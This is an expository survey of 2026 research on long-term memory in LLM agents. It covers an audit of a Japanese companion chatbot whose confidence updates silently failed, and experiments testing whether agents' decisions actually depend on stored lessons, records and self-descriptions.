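Consolidation is supposed to let well-supported entries outrank one-off impressions. In some memory systems, the software raises an entry's confidence when a new observation repeats it, instead of storing a copy, and lowers it when an observation contradicts it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) checked whether these updates were happening in an agent they had built. They were not happening in two of the agent's three long-lasting stores, although a developer who had read the design might assume they were.

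### Lita and its stores

The agent, Lita, is a companion chatbot that holds friendly conversations over weeks and starts some of them itself. Nine of the researchers' colleagues at a Japanese company used it in Japanese on Slack, a workplace messaging service, for about 32 days in March and April 2026. Ikeda also had a test account. Lita ran on Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model that the researchers did not train further, so anything it learned about its users or itself had to be in its memory stores.

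| Store | Contents | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | The latest turns of conversation | 20 turns |
| Long-term memory | Facts about each user | 100 per user |
| User model | Observations about each user's patterns of behaviour | 12 per user (three on each of four dimensions) |
| Self-narrative | First-person notes on what Lita had "noticed" about itself | 50 |

The self-narrative, Lita's self-model, is a list rather than a graph. Each entry belongs to one of four chapters: self, relationship, values or growth.

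The user model and the self-narrative used the same confidence rule. A new entry starts at 0.3. Each later observation that matches it should add 0.1, and each one that contradicts it should subtract 0.15. After $m$ matches and $k$ contradictions, an entry's confidence should therefore be

$$c = 0.3 + 0.1m - 0.15k.$$

The system regards an entry as settled at 0.7, which takes four matches and no contradictions.

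Confidence mattered in two places. When a store was full, the software deleted the entry with the lowest confidence. Whenever Lita generated text, the software put the eight self-narrative entries with the highest confidence into the prompt, along with the top two user-model entries on each dimension.

### The audit procedure

The audit takes four inputs: the agent's self-description, its users' judgements of that description, the write logs and the source code. The auditor first breaks the self-description into testable claims. For each claim, the auditor works out from the design which mechanism should make it true and which records would show that the mechanism ran. The auditor then compares the claim with the users' judgements and the records, and labels it supported, contradicted or unresolved. If a mechanism never ran, the auditor can also replay the logged entries through a repaired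 version of it.

The auditor can mark a claim "unresolved" but has to give a reason. Perhaps nobody checked the claim, or somebody did and the records didn't settle it. The procedure requires logs and source code, so developers can carry it out but users can't.

### How one fault turned "most established" into "oldest"

Lita's software wrote 839 entries to the three long-lasting stores. Long-term memory worked: it kept all 253 of its facts, and the system retrieved 39 of them more than once. The user model kept 106 of its 402 observations, and the self-narrative kept 50 of its 184 entries. In these two stores, every entry still had a confidence of 0.3, no entry had an observation count above one, and the software had flagged no contradictions.

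The cause was the test for whether two entries match. The program converted both to lower case, split them into words at the spaces, and required at least three words in common. Japanese does not put spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as one long word. None of the 1,225 pairs among the final 50 self-narrative entries shared even one such "word." Even an exact copy of an entry would have failed the test, because the two would have shared only one word.

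Because every confidence value was 0.3, both uses of confidence failed. The rule meant to delete the weakest entry deleted the oldest. Sorting by confidence left the entries in the order the system had written them, so the eight "most established" entries in the prompt were the eight oldest that remained.

Together, these two effects turned the self-narrative into a queue. Once the store was full, each new entry went in fiftieth place, at the back. It reached the prompt only after the system had written 42 more entries, and it was deleted after another eight. The part of the prompt that described Lita therefore always lacked its most recent observations about itself.

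Because of the fault, the user model kept the latest observations instead of the best supported ones. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the user who talked most and 10 of 15 about the one who talked least. Ikeda and Ishikawa report a correlation of −0.588 between the number of messages an account sent and the share of its observations that survived. Much of this follows from the store's limit of 12 observations per user. Even if the matching test had worked, at least 49 of the 61 could not have remained as separate entries. But a repeated observation would then have strengthened an existing entry instead of pushing another one out. The 73.6% loss therefore doesn't measure the fault, and the confidence values that never changed are much better evidence of it.

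The researchers also found two mechanisms that the deployed program never called. One should have condensed the self-narrative every week, and the other should have removed low-confidence entries.

### What the users believed

After the month ended, the nine colleagues filled in a questionnaire. It included seven statements about Lita's character, which Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted from the self-narrative store and Ikeda had revised. Except in the last row, the table gives average ratings as a percentage of the scale, where 50% is the midpoint.

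| Claim | Users' judgement | What the records show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Words about sound appear in 18.2% of the messages Lita started and 3.5% of the users' messages | Supported |
| It remembered past conversations | 66.7% | Long-term memory kept every fact | Supported |
| It understood my interests | 50.0% | The user model never strengthened an observation and discarded most of them | Intended mechanism contradicted, understanding by other routes unresolved |
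| It feels itself changing through its conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | The self-narrative never merged or strengthened an entry | Intended mechanism contradicted, change by other routes unresolved |

The last two outcomes are separate because the claim can be true even if the mechanism is broken. The 106 surviving observations about users could still enter the prompts, so Lita may have had some understanding of people's interests. Conversations may also have changed Lita in ways its designers did not plan.

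Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that users can check an agent's claims when the evidence is in its behaviour or in their own experience, but not when it is in the agent's internal mechanisms. For example, users notice when the agent brings up something from last week, but not when it discards an observation. They suggest that users who see a few successful recalls also trust parts of the memory they can't see.

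The questionnaire offers only weak support for this explanation. It was anonymous, so the researchers could not link ratings to logs and test whether the person who lost 49 of 61 observations felt less understood. Users also had little contact with Lita. Seven of the nine had sessions of under five minutes, and Lita sent only 123 of the 19,734 messages it drafted to bring up a memory. That alone could explain why few people thought they had changed it. Wording also seems to matter, since "understood me" scored 24.1% and "understood my interests" scored 50.0%, although both depend mainly on the same store.

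The researchers also did not ask how people thought the memory worked. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, found that some users believed a chatbot's memory lasted only for a single conversation. People with different ideas of how an agent's memory works may mean different things when they rate it. Even so, one case is enough to show that users can give a memory middling or favourable ratings when part of it has never worked.

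### Replaying the history with a working test

To find out what a working test would have done, Ikeda and Ishikawa reran the 184 self-narrative entries through the store in their original order. They kept the size limit and the confidence rule but had GPT-4o decide whether two entries matched, under two criteria. Under the strict criterion, both entries had to record the same specific realisation. Under the redundancy criterion, the second entry only had to add nothing new about Lita.

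| Matching test | Entries merged | Entries deleted for lack of space | Entries that became settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0 (0%) | 134 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, strict | 1 (0.5%) | 133 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, redundancy | 47 (25.5%) | 87 | 2 |

The two criteria give such different results because Lita kept drawing similar conclusions about itself from new events involving things such as a washing machine, frozen dumplings or the thickness of soba broth. The researchers therefore suggest that consolidation compare the traits that entries imply instead of the events they describe. However, comparing traits makes overgeneral entries such as "I am bad with dates" more likely, and each merge then raises the confidence assigned to them.

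Under the redundancy criterion, the lowest confidence among the eight entries in the prompt rose from 0.3 to 0.5, so the ranking worked again. But the replay used entries the broken system had written. A working system would have put different entries in the prompts, and Lita would probably have written different ones in response.

The 25.5% figure also depends heavily on the instructions to GPT-4o. The researchers tried three wordings of the redundancy criterion on the fifteen most similar pairs, and GPT-4o judged 100%, 6.7% and 40% of the pairs redundant. They used the third wording. When they translated the instructions from Japanese into English, the share judged redundant in a set of 398 pairs fell from 5.8% to 0.3%.

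Human judgement did not provide a firmer standard. Two members of the research team separately labelled 100 pairs, using the same wording as GPT-4o. They gave the same answer on redundancy for 58 pairs, which is hardly better than chance. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa, for which *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

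where $p_a$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. One coder called 36% of the pairs redundant and the other 24%. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would have agreed on $0.36 \times 0.24 + 0.64 \times 0.76$, or about 57%, of the pairs. Kappa is therefore about 0.02, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the strict criterion it was 0.08.

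Both coders called the same nine pairs redundant, but chance alone would produce between eight and nine such pairs. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the labels are the same, but that doesn't explain the low value here.

Ikeda and Ishikawa then estimated GPT-4o's errors from the human labels and repeated the replay, accounting for those errors. The share of entries merged rose to 37.5% when they used only the pairs on which the coders agreed, and to 52.2% or 63.0% when they used one coder's labels alone. The number of settled entries rose from two to between five and eleven.

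Better instructions might have raised agreement. In *MemUse* (2026), a study of memory in chatbots, two annotators judged whether replies showed memory of an earlier topic, and their kappa was 0.19. Two new annotators, who first went through three worked examples, reached a kappa of 0.57. Because the annotators also changed, it is unclear how much the examples contributed. Both Lita coders co-wrote the study, and their shared background, if it had any effect, probably made them agree more.

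Under the strict criterion, a working test would have merged only one entry in 184, so a write log with no merges could come from a healthy store whose entries were nearly all new. The log alone therefore couldn't show whether the test worked, but the source code showed that the test could not succeed on Japanese text.

### Why the contents of a store don't reveal its dynamics

A store's contents are its entries at one moment. Its dynamics are how entries arrive, gain or lose strength, merge and disappear. Two stores could contain the same fifty sentences, one because those sentences had the most evidence behind them and the other because they arrived most recently. A developer who read only the sentences could not tell the stores apart.

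Lita's users could list what it remembered about them at any time, but the list showed only the current contents. Ikeda had better access and exported the whole self-narrative store twice in April, once to have the seven statements drafted and once to check them against newer entries. The statements were a reasonable summary of the store's contents, but nobody found the fault for another four months.

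Likewise, even if the history supported the deadline entry when the agent wrote it, that doesn't show whether later evidence could have changed it. Suppose the agent has since failed twenty times to double-check a date. If the contradiction test can't recognise these failures, the entry will stay the same.

The agent's answers are not much more informative. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* that a wrong answer doesn't show which stage of the memory system failed. In one of their examples, a small Qwen3 model overwrote a fact about a car with an unrelated preference for hiking. The update ran, and the error would show up only when someone asked about the car. *MemFail* (2026) provides tests that distinguish failures of summarising, storing and retrieving. These tests can show which errors a system tends to make, but only the write log records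 what happened to a particular agent's memory.

### Which figures to log

Lita is one system in one language, so the audit can't show how common such faults are, but other developers have found similar ones in their own systems. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026) describes adding a memory to CUGA, an IBM assistant. One path through the code never called the function that writes to the memory, so the memory never grew. The team had already run a 50-task evaluation on this version and found no significant effect of memory. They could easily have taken that result as evidence that the memory was useless.

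Usage counts can miss such faults. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined their own memory system, which is meant to learn which ways of searching work best. For each option, the system keeps two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and estimates the option's quality as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which starts at ½. Feedback $r$ between 0 and 1 adds $r$ to $\alpha$ and $1-r$ to $\beta$. After 5,657 uses, all 459 options still had an estimate of exactly ½, although their usage counters had kept rising.

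The system treated a lack of feedback as $r = ½$. This adds the same amount to both numbers, so the estimate doesn't change but becomes harder to move. One fully positive result raises a new option's estimate by 0.167, but after 200 neutral results, the same positive result raises it by only 0.0025. One cause of the missing feedback was that two parts of the program treated different session identifiers as genuine, so feedback could not reach the options it was about. In a controlled test of 120 searches, no estimates moved with the wrong kind of identifier, while the estimates for all 82 options the system tried moved with the right kind.

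Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish three questions about a mechanism: whether it is implemented, whether the running program reaches it, and whether it has any effect. Lita's weekly consolidation was implemented, but the program never reached it because nothing called it. The matching test was implemented and reached, but it had no effect. Detecting that lack of effect requires data from the running system.

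For a self-knowledge graph, the three papers between them suggest logging:

- how many entries the system writes, merges and deletes in each store, and whether the total grows
- the full distribution of confidence values, and how many have moved from their starting point
- what share of entries survives, broken down by user or topic
- how much evidence the entries have behind them in total before and after each merge

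The last figure reveals lost evidence. Jayaram and colleagues' system distilled 290 short lessons from one model's runs and merged them into 191 guidelines, each with a count of the lessons behind it. After the merge, the counts must still add up to 290. An earlier version of the software silently dropped the counts at this step.

The distribution is more useful than a single pass-or-fail result. Bhardwaj and colleagues' automatic check reports that a system is learning if any one value has moved, so a system with 164 stuck values and one that has moved would pass. The check can also raise a false alarm, because evenly balanced feedback leaves an estimate at ½, just as missing feedback does. A count of how often each scheduled step has run would be worth adding to the list, since it would have revealed Lita's missing weekly consolidation within two weeks.

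Checks can fail silently too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal assistant over eight weeks. People reading the output caught about 70% of them, while the automated tests mostly kept passing. Sixty-seven of the system's checks had been running empty commands for months. Wu recommends breaking the system on purpose to see whether each check detects the fault. For a memory, a developer can add a duplicate and a contradiction and see whether the confidence values change. Storing the same Japanese sentence twice would have exposed Lita's fault in minutes.

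A high merge count doesn't prove that a memory is working well, because an update mechanism can run and still make the memory worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a long series of puzzles and forced it to keep revising its memory. The model's accuracy was 43.2% when it rewrote its notes in place and 76.6% when it kept the raw records of its attempts without consolidating them.

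High confidence can also mislead, because rules like Lita's measure how often an observation recurs. In the IBM project, many runs had contributed to a guideline for reading long lists from a service, which was to keep requesting pages until one had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service sent five items at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without the guideline. Jayaram and colleagues corrected the wording by hand, because their system had no way to detect that a guideline supported by many runs was wrong.

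## Whether the agent's decisions depend on what the store says

The IBM assistant failed its task because it followed a stored guideline. An agent can also have an accurate, well-supported entry in its prompt and act as if the entry weren't there. An entry such as "I double-check dates" is only a few of the thousands of words that the language model processes before it acts, and nothing in the software makes the action agree with it. A developer who reads that entry in the graph therefore can't assume that it describes how the agent behaves.

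In an ordinary program, a setting such as "check dates: yes" works because someone wrote code that looks it up and runs the check. The deadline entry has no such code, and the network's weights determine whether it has any effect, so developers have to find out by experiment.

### Experience faithfulness

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, call the property in question experience faithfulness: the degree to which an agent's decisions causally depend on the stored experience it is given. They studied agents that improve by accumulating experience while the weights of the model stay fixed. Such an agent's output is

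$$y = \pi_\theta([x;\ M^{\text{raw}}(x);\ M^{\text{cond}}(x)]).$$

$x$ is the task, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, and the square brackets join the pieces into one prompt. $M^{\text{raw}}(x)$ is the raw experience retrieved for the task, meaning step-by-step records of earlier successful attempts. $M^{\text{cond}}(x)$ is the condensed experience, meaning short lessons a model drew from earlier successes and failures.

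The formula describes what goes into the prompt, but a function doesn't have to depend on all of its inputs. For example, $f(a, b) = a + 0 \cdot b$ takes $b$ as an input but gives the same result whatever $b$ is. Researchers have to alter the lessons and rerun the agent to find out whether $y$ depends on them.

Faithfulness in this sense has nothing to do with truth. An agent that acts on a false entry is faithful to it.

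Zhao and colleagues used five kinds of change:

| Intervention | Applied to | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Raw and condensed | The introductory line, such as "Here are some examples", with nothing after it |
| Irrelevant | Raw and condensed | Records or statements unrelated to the task, such as "Literature contains various genres and styles" |
| Shuffle | Raw | The steps of each record in random order |
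| Corrupt | Condensed | The lessons with some of their words missing or replaced by error codes |
| Filler | Condensed | Rows of dots, asterisks and other symbols |

They applied these to four agent frameworks. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet give a single agent both kinds of experience, and G-Memory gives both to a team of agents. ReasoningBank, which Nakayashiki used to study lessons from bad luck, gives only condensed lessons. The tests covered 13 language models and nine environments, including science questions, competition mathematics, online shopping and simulated household chores.

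### What happened when researchers altered the records

Agents depended heavily on the raw records. With G-Memory and the model Qwen3-235B, they completed 78.4% of the 134 household tasks. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the raw records with irrelevant ones, the rate fell to 47.8%, a drop of 41 tasks. Replacing the condensed lessons with symbols lowered it to 77.6%, a drop of one task. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in raw records that the agents had collected themselves reduced the success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%.

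The pattern was similar in a single agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ExpeL, answered 53 of 100 trivia questions correctly with the original lessons and between 47 and 56 with altered ones. With so few questions, differences of that size could be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that detailed records draw attention away from the lessons. ReasoningBank provides a test, because its agents have only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on all four groups of web tasks. But corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better. The lessons apparently helped for some reason other than their content, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a block of text, or its style, may have been responsible.

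The simplest test of a self-knowledge graph is to switch it off and see whether the agent gets worse, but this may not show whether the agent's decisions depend on what the graph says. The ReasoningBank agents got worse without their lessons, yet they would have done about as well with meaningless symbols in their place.

Among six Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones succeeded more often but still relied much more on raw records than on lessons. Each model had written its own lessons, so the larger models presumably had better ones.

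### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues think the lessons are part of the problem, because they are often vague or don't fit the task. They examined cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. Some agents drifted towards a task the lessons suggested, some relied on outdated assumptions about a web page, and some jumped to conclusions without checking. Drifting off the task accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B, depending on the website, and for 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

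In one case, a user asked what refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent had a stored lesson not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. It followed the lesson, reported a total from the list of orders, and failed. Without the lesson, it opened the order, found the shipping fee and succeeded.

This is strange evidence that agents ignore condensed lessons, because the agent did exactly what the lesson advised. It suggests that lessons can change individual decisions even when they barely affect the average success rate. If lessons turn five failures into successes and five successes into failures, the average stays the same.

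A second proposed cause is how the network processes its prompt. Zhao and colleagues used gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes in the numbers that represent the text, to estimate how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of several Qwen3 models. The condensed lessons had little influence at any layer, and the raw records had a moderate influence. In the later layers, the record of the current attempt had the most influence. These estimates are only a rough guide to how the output would change if someone rewrote part of the prompt.

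An agent also has little need for stored experience on some tasks. On two sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 62 and 48 with its stored experience intact. With altered experience, whether raw or condensed, it scored 63 to 65 on the first set and 43 to 47 on the second. The model probably knew many of the answers from training.

### When agents follow stored statements too readily

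Other experiments found that short stored statements have large effects. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents advice that was plausible but wrong for the task. The advice was a list of dos and don'ts that named real buttons and links on the site. A language model judged that the five models followed the wrong advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of tasks.

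Following the advice lowered the success rates of stronger models more. In the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B complied, its success rate was 49.0% without the advice and 23.5% with it. For the weakest model, Gemma-4-E4B, the rates were 23.4% and 21.3%. These figures probably overstate the effect on tasks in general, because Chen and colleagues selected 77 tasks in which memory had already changed the outcome for one of two Qwen models.

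The same experiment helps explain why its results differ so much from those of Zhao and colleagues. When the agents received advice meant for another task on the same website, their success rate changed by at most three percentage points. Irrelevant advice and rows of symbols don't recommend any particular action, so a model can ignore them, whereas wrong advice about the task at hand recommends a different action. Nakayashiki's lessons from failed runs were also condensed, yet they swayed models towards the worse tool. So a developer who wants to know whether an entry affects decisions should replace it separately with nonsense and with an entry that calls for a different decision. It is still unclear, though, why ReasoningBank's agents did better with symbols than with no lessons at all.

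Agents seem to be at least as responsive to stored information when it is kept as a graph. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared four memory systems, including a graph called Graphiti. Every stored answer had been correct when the system recorded it. Some new questions were the same as the stored ones, while others shared much of the evidence but needed a different answer. On one benchmark, Graphiti raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 68.0% to 87.4% on the repeated questions and lowered it from 71.3% to 58.3% on those that needed a different answer. Across three benchmarks and two models, Graphiti always produced both the largest gain and the largest loss of the four systems.

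Tang and colleagues then varied how much evidence a question shared with the stored case. Memory did the most harm when the overlap was intermediate, because the case was similar enough to influence the model but different enough to mislead it. For instance, an agent that once misread an American-style date might store "swap the day and the month". That entry would do the most harm when a British client sent a similar-looking date.

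Training can probably make an agent's decisions depend more on its store. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes small models trained by reinforcement learning to keep notes in files, which they need because the software periodically clears their context. The average success rate fell by 14.1 percentage points when the researchers blanked the notes at the first clearing, and by 11.5 points when they substituted notes from a different task. These notes were about an unfinished job, which makes them harder to do without than general lessons.

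### What this suggests for self-knowledge graphs

Most entries in a self-knowledge graph, such as "I double-check dates", are condensed, much more like ReasoningBank's lessons than step-by-step records of a session. If the results of Zhao and colleagues carry over, a developer could delete or rewrite many such entries without changing what the agent does, and so couldn't predict its behaviour from them. Giving the agent the original session along with the entry might give the entry more influence, and provenance links would make that session easy to find.

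This is an inference, because none of these experiments altered an agent's description of itself. Self-descriptions might influence an agent more than task lessons do. In the ID-RAG election, for example, Alice's actions fitted her stored traits better when she could retrieve them. But self-descriptions might have less influence, because a statement such as "I am careful" doesn't recommend a particular action. Judging by the experiments with wrong advice, "Compare every deadline with the source document before sending" is more likely to affect what an agent does than "I am careful with dates".

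The timing of retrieval matters too. In a follow-up paper, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents request stored experience while reasoning, instead of always receiving it at the start or at every step. The agents wrote a special marker to request experience, and the software then retrieved it. This worked better than the fixed schedules in nearly all settings, across four frameworks and seven models. Removing the experience where agents had requested it made them perform worse, and supplying it at random points didn't give comparable gains. The markers also give developers a log of when the agent consulted its store, although an agent can consult an entry and then disregard it.

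### Which part of a record a decision depends on

A decision that depends on a record may depend on the wrong part of it. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out which part matters. Suppose an agent's log records that action A scored 0.9 and then that action B scored 0.1. Asked to choose between them, the agent chooses A. It may have compared the scores, but it would also have chosen A if it always picks the action recorded first or prefers the name "A".

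To tell these rules apart, ReplayLens changes one relationship in the log at a time, rebuilds the memory from the altered log, and has the agent decide again. The table shows which action each rule would lead to. Renaming swaps the two actions' names in both the log and the menu, and the table lists the chosen action by its original name.

| Change to the log | Best score | First record | Prefers the name "A" |
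|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A |
| Swap the scores, so A has 0.1 and B has 0.9 | B | A | A |
| Move the intact pairs, so B with 0.1 comes first | A | B | A |
| Exchange the names everywhere | A | A | B |

Each rule responds to only one of the changes, so a developer can tell the rules apart without looking inside the agent. An agent that uses its records sensibly should change its decision when the scores are swapped, and only then.

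A similar test would work for self-knowledge. Suppose a graph contains the entries "I often misread dates in emails" and "I rarely misread dates in calendars". If the agent uses these entries, swapping "often" and "rarely" should make it check calendar dates more and email dates less. Reversing the order of the entries should not change its behavior.

### Why two memories can pass the same tests and still differ

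Xu and colleagues also showed that ordinary tests can miss such differences entirely. They trained two kinds of small network, which they call memory writers, to turn a history of scores into a choice. Each history had 32 records, eight in a row for each of four actions. One action scored between 0.78 and 0.94, and the others scored between 0.06 and 0.22. Both kinds learned to choose the action with the highest total after subtracting ½ from every score.

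The additive writer keeps a running total for each action:

$$h_a = \sum_{t=1}^{32} (u_t - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\mathbf{1}[k_t = a],$$

where $k_t$ is the action in record $t$, $u_t$ is its score, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the record is about action $a$ and 0 otherwise. The order of the records can't affect a sum. The recurrent writer instead updates one internal state after each record, and each new state depends on the one before it, so the order can matter.

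The researchers trained five pairs of writers, each with one additive and one recurrent writer. The two writers in each pair always made the same choices on new histories arranged in the usual way, and also when the memory was empty. Neither an accuracy test nor a comparison with the memory switched off could therefore distinguish them. The researchers then rearranged the records, keeping each score with its action. The recurrent writers changed between 53.8% and 79.6% of their decisions, depending on the pair, while the additive writers changed none.

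The correct answer was the same in every order, so the recurrent writers had learned to rely on something irrelevant. During training, the records for each action always came in one block, and nothing discouraged the networks from using that arrangement. The ordinary tests used the same arrangement, so they couldn't reveal this reliance. The networks were tiny and the new order was unlike anything in their training, and the rates are not an estimate for language models. But the experiment shows that two systems can agree on every ordinary test and still use their records differently.

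The order of records can also affect decisions by changing which records the store keeps. Xu and colleagues tested a memory with 16 slots that deletes its oldest entries when full, much as Lita's self-narrative ended up doing. Loading the same events in a different order changed which ones were kept, and this changed more than half of the decisions. Restoring an agent's memory from an unordered backup could therefore change its behaviour even if every record in the backup were correct.

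### What GPT-6 Astra did

Xu and colleagues ran the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, a large commercial model. The model read histories of 24 records and chose among four ways of selecting data to train a classifier. Swapping the scores changed 80.7% of its decisions. Moving intact records or consistently renaming the actions changed none. With both the original and the swapped scores, the model always chose the action with the highest average score.

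This is about as good a result as a developer could hope for, since the model did what someone reading the log would expect and the experiment shows that the scores affected its decisions. But the histories were short, every record had a score, and the model had only four possible actions. A stored statement like "I double-check dates" has no score, and there is no simple rule for how an agent should act on it.

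In another experiment, the model could gather new evidence. It saw eight earlier trials of ways to build a classifier, ran three new trials, and then submitted one design. Because its choices varied from run to run, the researchers ran each condition twice and subtracted the ordinary variation:

$$T = D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}},$$

where $D_{\text{between}}$ is the rate of disagreement between runs with different histories and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average rate between repeated runs with the same history. After the scores were swapped, the submitted design always differed from the one chosen with the true history, so $D_{\text{between}}$ was 1. Repeated runs disagreed 12.5% of the time on average, which gives $T = 0.875$. Moving intact records gave a value of 0.

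With the false scores, the quality of the submitted design fell from 0.618 to 0.359, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A simple program that ran three random trials and then picked the design with the highest score it had seen reached 0.443 with the same false history. Perhaps the false scores led the model to try designs similar to bad ones. It couldn't easily have discovered the error, because the rules didn't allow it to repeat an old trial.

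The model recovered better when it could test the options. In 24 debugging tasks, it read four earlier results and then tested candidate fixes before submitting one. Swapping the earlier results changed 60.4% of its first choices but only 16.7% of its final ones. So a stored entry can strongly affect an agent's first action, then lose most of its effect once the agent sees new evidence. Developers who look only at the final choice may conclude that the entry had little influence.

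### Robots that follow their records, and robots that only react to them

Robots' decisions followed their stored records perfectly in one case, but apparently not in several others. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BEYOND SUCCESS RATE*, studied simulated robots that use memory. In their ChainBench tasks, a robot sees which of two drawers holds an object and, after other episodes, has to open that drawer when both are closed and look the same. It chose correctly in 53.0% of 202 trials without memory, about what guessing would give, and every time with memory. It completed the task 74.3% of the time with memory, up from 39.1%, and the remaining failures came from its movements.

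Luo and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether the choice depended on the stored fact. In 401 trials, replacing the record with a different record of the same fact changed no decisions, while replacing it with one that gave a different location changed all 401.

However, a scripted program read the records, which the researchers had curated. The program compared each record with typical examples of the possible answers and chose the closest match, so its decisions depended on the record by design. The experiment illustrates what success looks like, but it doesn't show that a neural network would read a self-knowledge graph in the same way.

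Robots with learned memories, where a neural network stores and reads lists of numbers, gave a different result. In a task about remembering a colour, repeating a trial without altering the memory never changed the outcome, while replacing the memory with one that contained a different colour changed the outcome of 14.2% of 388 trials. This doesn't prove that the robot uses the stored colour, because replacing the memory with another of the same colour changed 13.1%, and altering the stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer can represent changed 11.9%.

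Luo and colleagues therefore measure fact specificity as a difference,

$$\theta = \rho_T - \rho_S,$$

where $\rho_T$ is the share of outcomes that change when the fact changes, and $\rho_S$ is the share that change when the memory is different but the fact is the same. Averaged over the two versions of the colour task, $\theta$ was about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. This doesn't prove that the robots ignored the colour, because the researchers couldn't establish that every replacement fully reached the part of the system that makes decisions. The robots also saw the colour again before acting and didn't need to remember it.

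The same comparison would improve tests of language models. A tester who changes "I once got a deadline wrong" to "I have never got a deadline wrong" should also try a rewording that keeps the meaning, such as "I made a mistake about a due date once". If the rewording changes the agent's behaviour as often as the reversal does, the agent is reacting to the wording.

Average success is a poor measure of dependence. In one version of the colour task, changing the fact altered 16.1% of the outcomes, but the success rate moved by only 3.6 percentage points because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. Some of the lessons that appeared to have no effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiments may also have changed decisions without much effect on average success.

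### Which entries to test

Rerunning an agent for every entry isn't practical when a graph has thousands of nodes, so developers have to choose which entries to test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WHEN IS A MEMORY SAFE ENOUGH TO ACT ON?*, distinguish memories that are relevant to a task, memories that support a particular action, and memories that are critical because an error in them would materially change the consequences of acting. A stored postal address may support two deliveries equally, but an error in it matters much more when the agent is sending a valuable parcel than when it is sending routine documents. For the same reason, the deadline entry is worth testing before the agent files a legal document, but probably not before it suggests a time for lunch.

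The researchers identify what an action depends on by keeping the action fixed, changing one fact about the simulated world, and seeing whether the result changes. This shows whether the action would go wrong if the fact were false, but not whether the agent used the fact when it chose the action. Testing that requires changing the stored entry for that fact and letting the agent choose again.

### Keeping beliefs outside the model

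Some designs narrow the gap by giving the language model less to decide. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, by Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), describes simulated townspeople whose opinions are numbers held outside the model. A fixed rule updates these numbers, whereas the graph in ID-RAG, which some of the same researchers worked on, never changed.

The townspeople discuss whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. Each agent has two counts, $\alpha$ for evidence in favour of rail and $\beta$ for evidence in favour of roads, and its belief in rail is $b = \alpha/(\alpha + \beta)$. When it hears a comment, a language model acting as appraiser rates the comment's support for rail as a number $e$ between 0 and 1. The program then updates the counts:

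$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha_0 + \gamma(\alpha - \alpha_0) + e, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta_0 + \gamma(\beta - \beta_0) + (1 - e).$$

The starting counts are $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, and the larger their sum $\kappa$, the more stubborn the agent. The factor $\gamma$, set to 0.7, reduces the weight of old evidence. If two agents start undecided, at $b = 0.5$, and hear a comment rated 0.9, the agent with $\kappa = 2$ moves to $1.9/3$, or about 0.63, while the agent with $\kappa = 16$ moves only to $8.9/17$, or about 0.52.

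This lets anyone with the log check every belief by recomputing it from the ratings, which nobody could do for a self-description that a language model rewrites. But the same language model produces both the ratings and everything the agents say. To get a comment from the model, the program turns the agent's belief into a phrase such as "genuinely torn and balanced" and puts it in the prompt.

The agents' comments generally matched their stored beliefs. Akbar and colleagues compared each speaker's belief with the appraiser's rating of the comment and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. When they asked the agents to state their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, the answers correlated with the stored beliefs at 0.98 to 0.99. These beliefs are numbers held outside the model, which has access to them only if the program passes on some version of them. The answers therefore show that the model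 can repeat a belief it has been given, not that it has found one through introspection.

High correlations can also hide a consistent bias. In one experiment, 20 easily persuaded agents started with an average belief of 0.50 and in theory should have settled near that value.

| Model | Correlation between the speaker's belief and the rating of the comment | Where the group settled |
|---|---|---|
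| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.94 | 0.01 |

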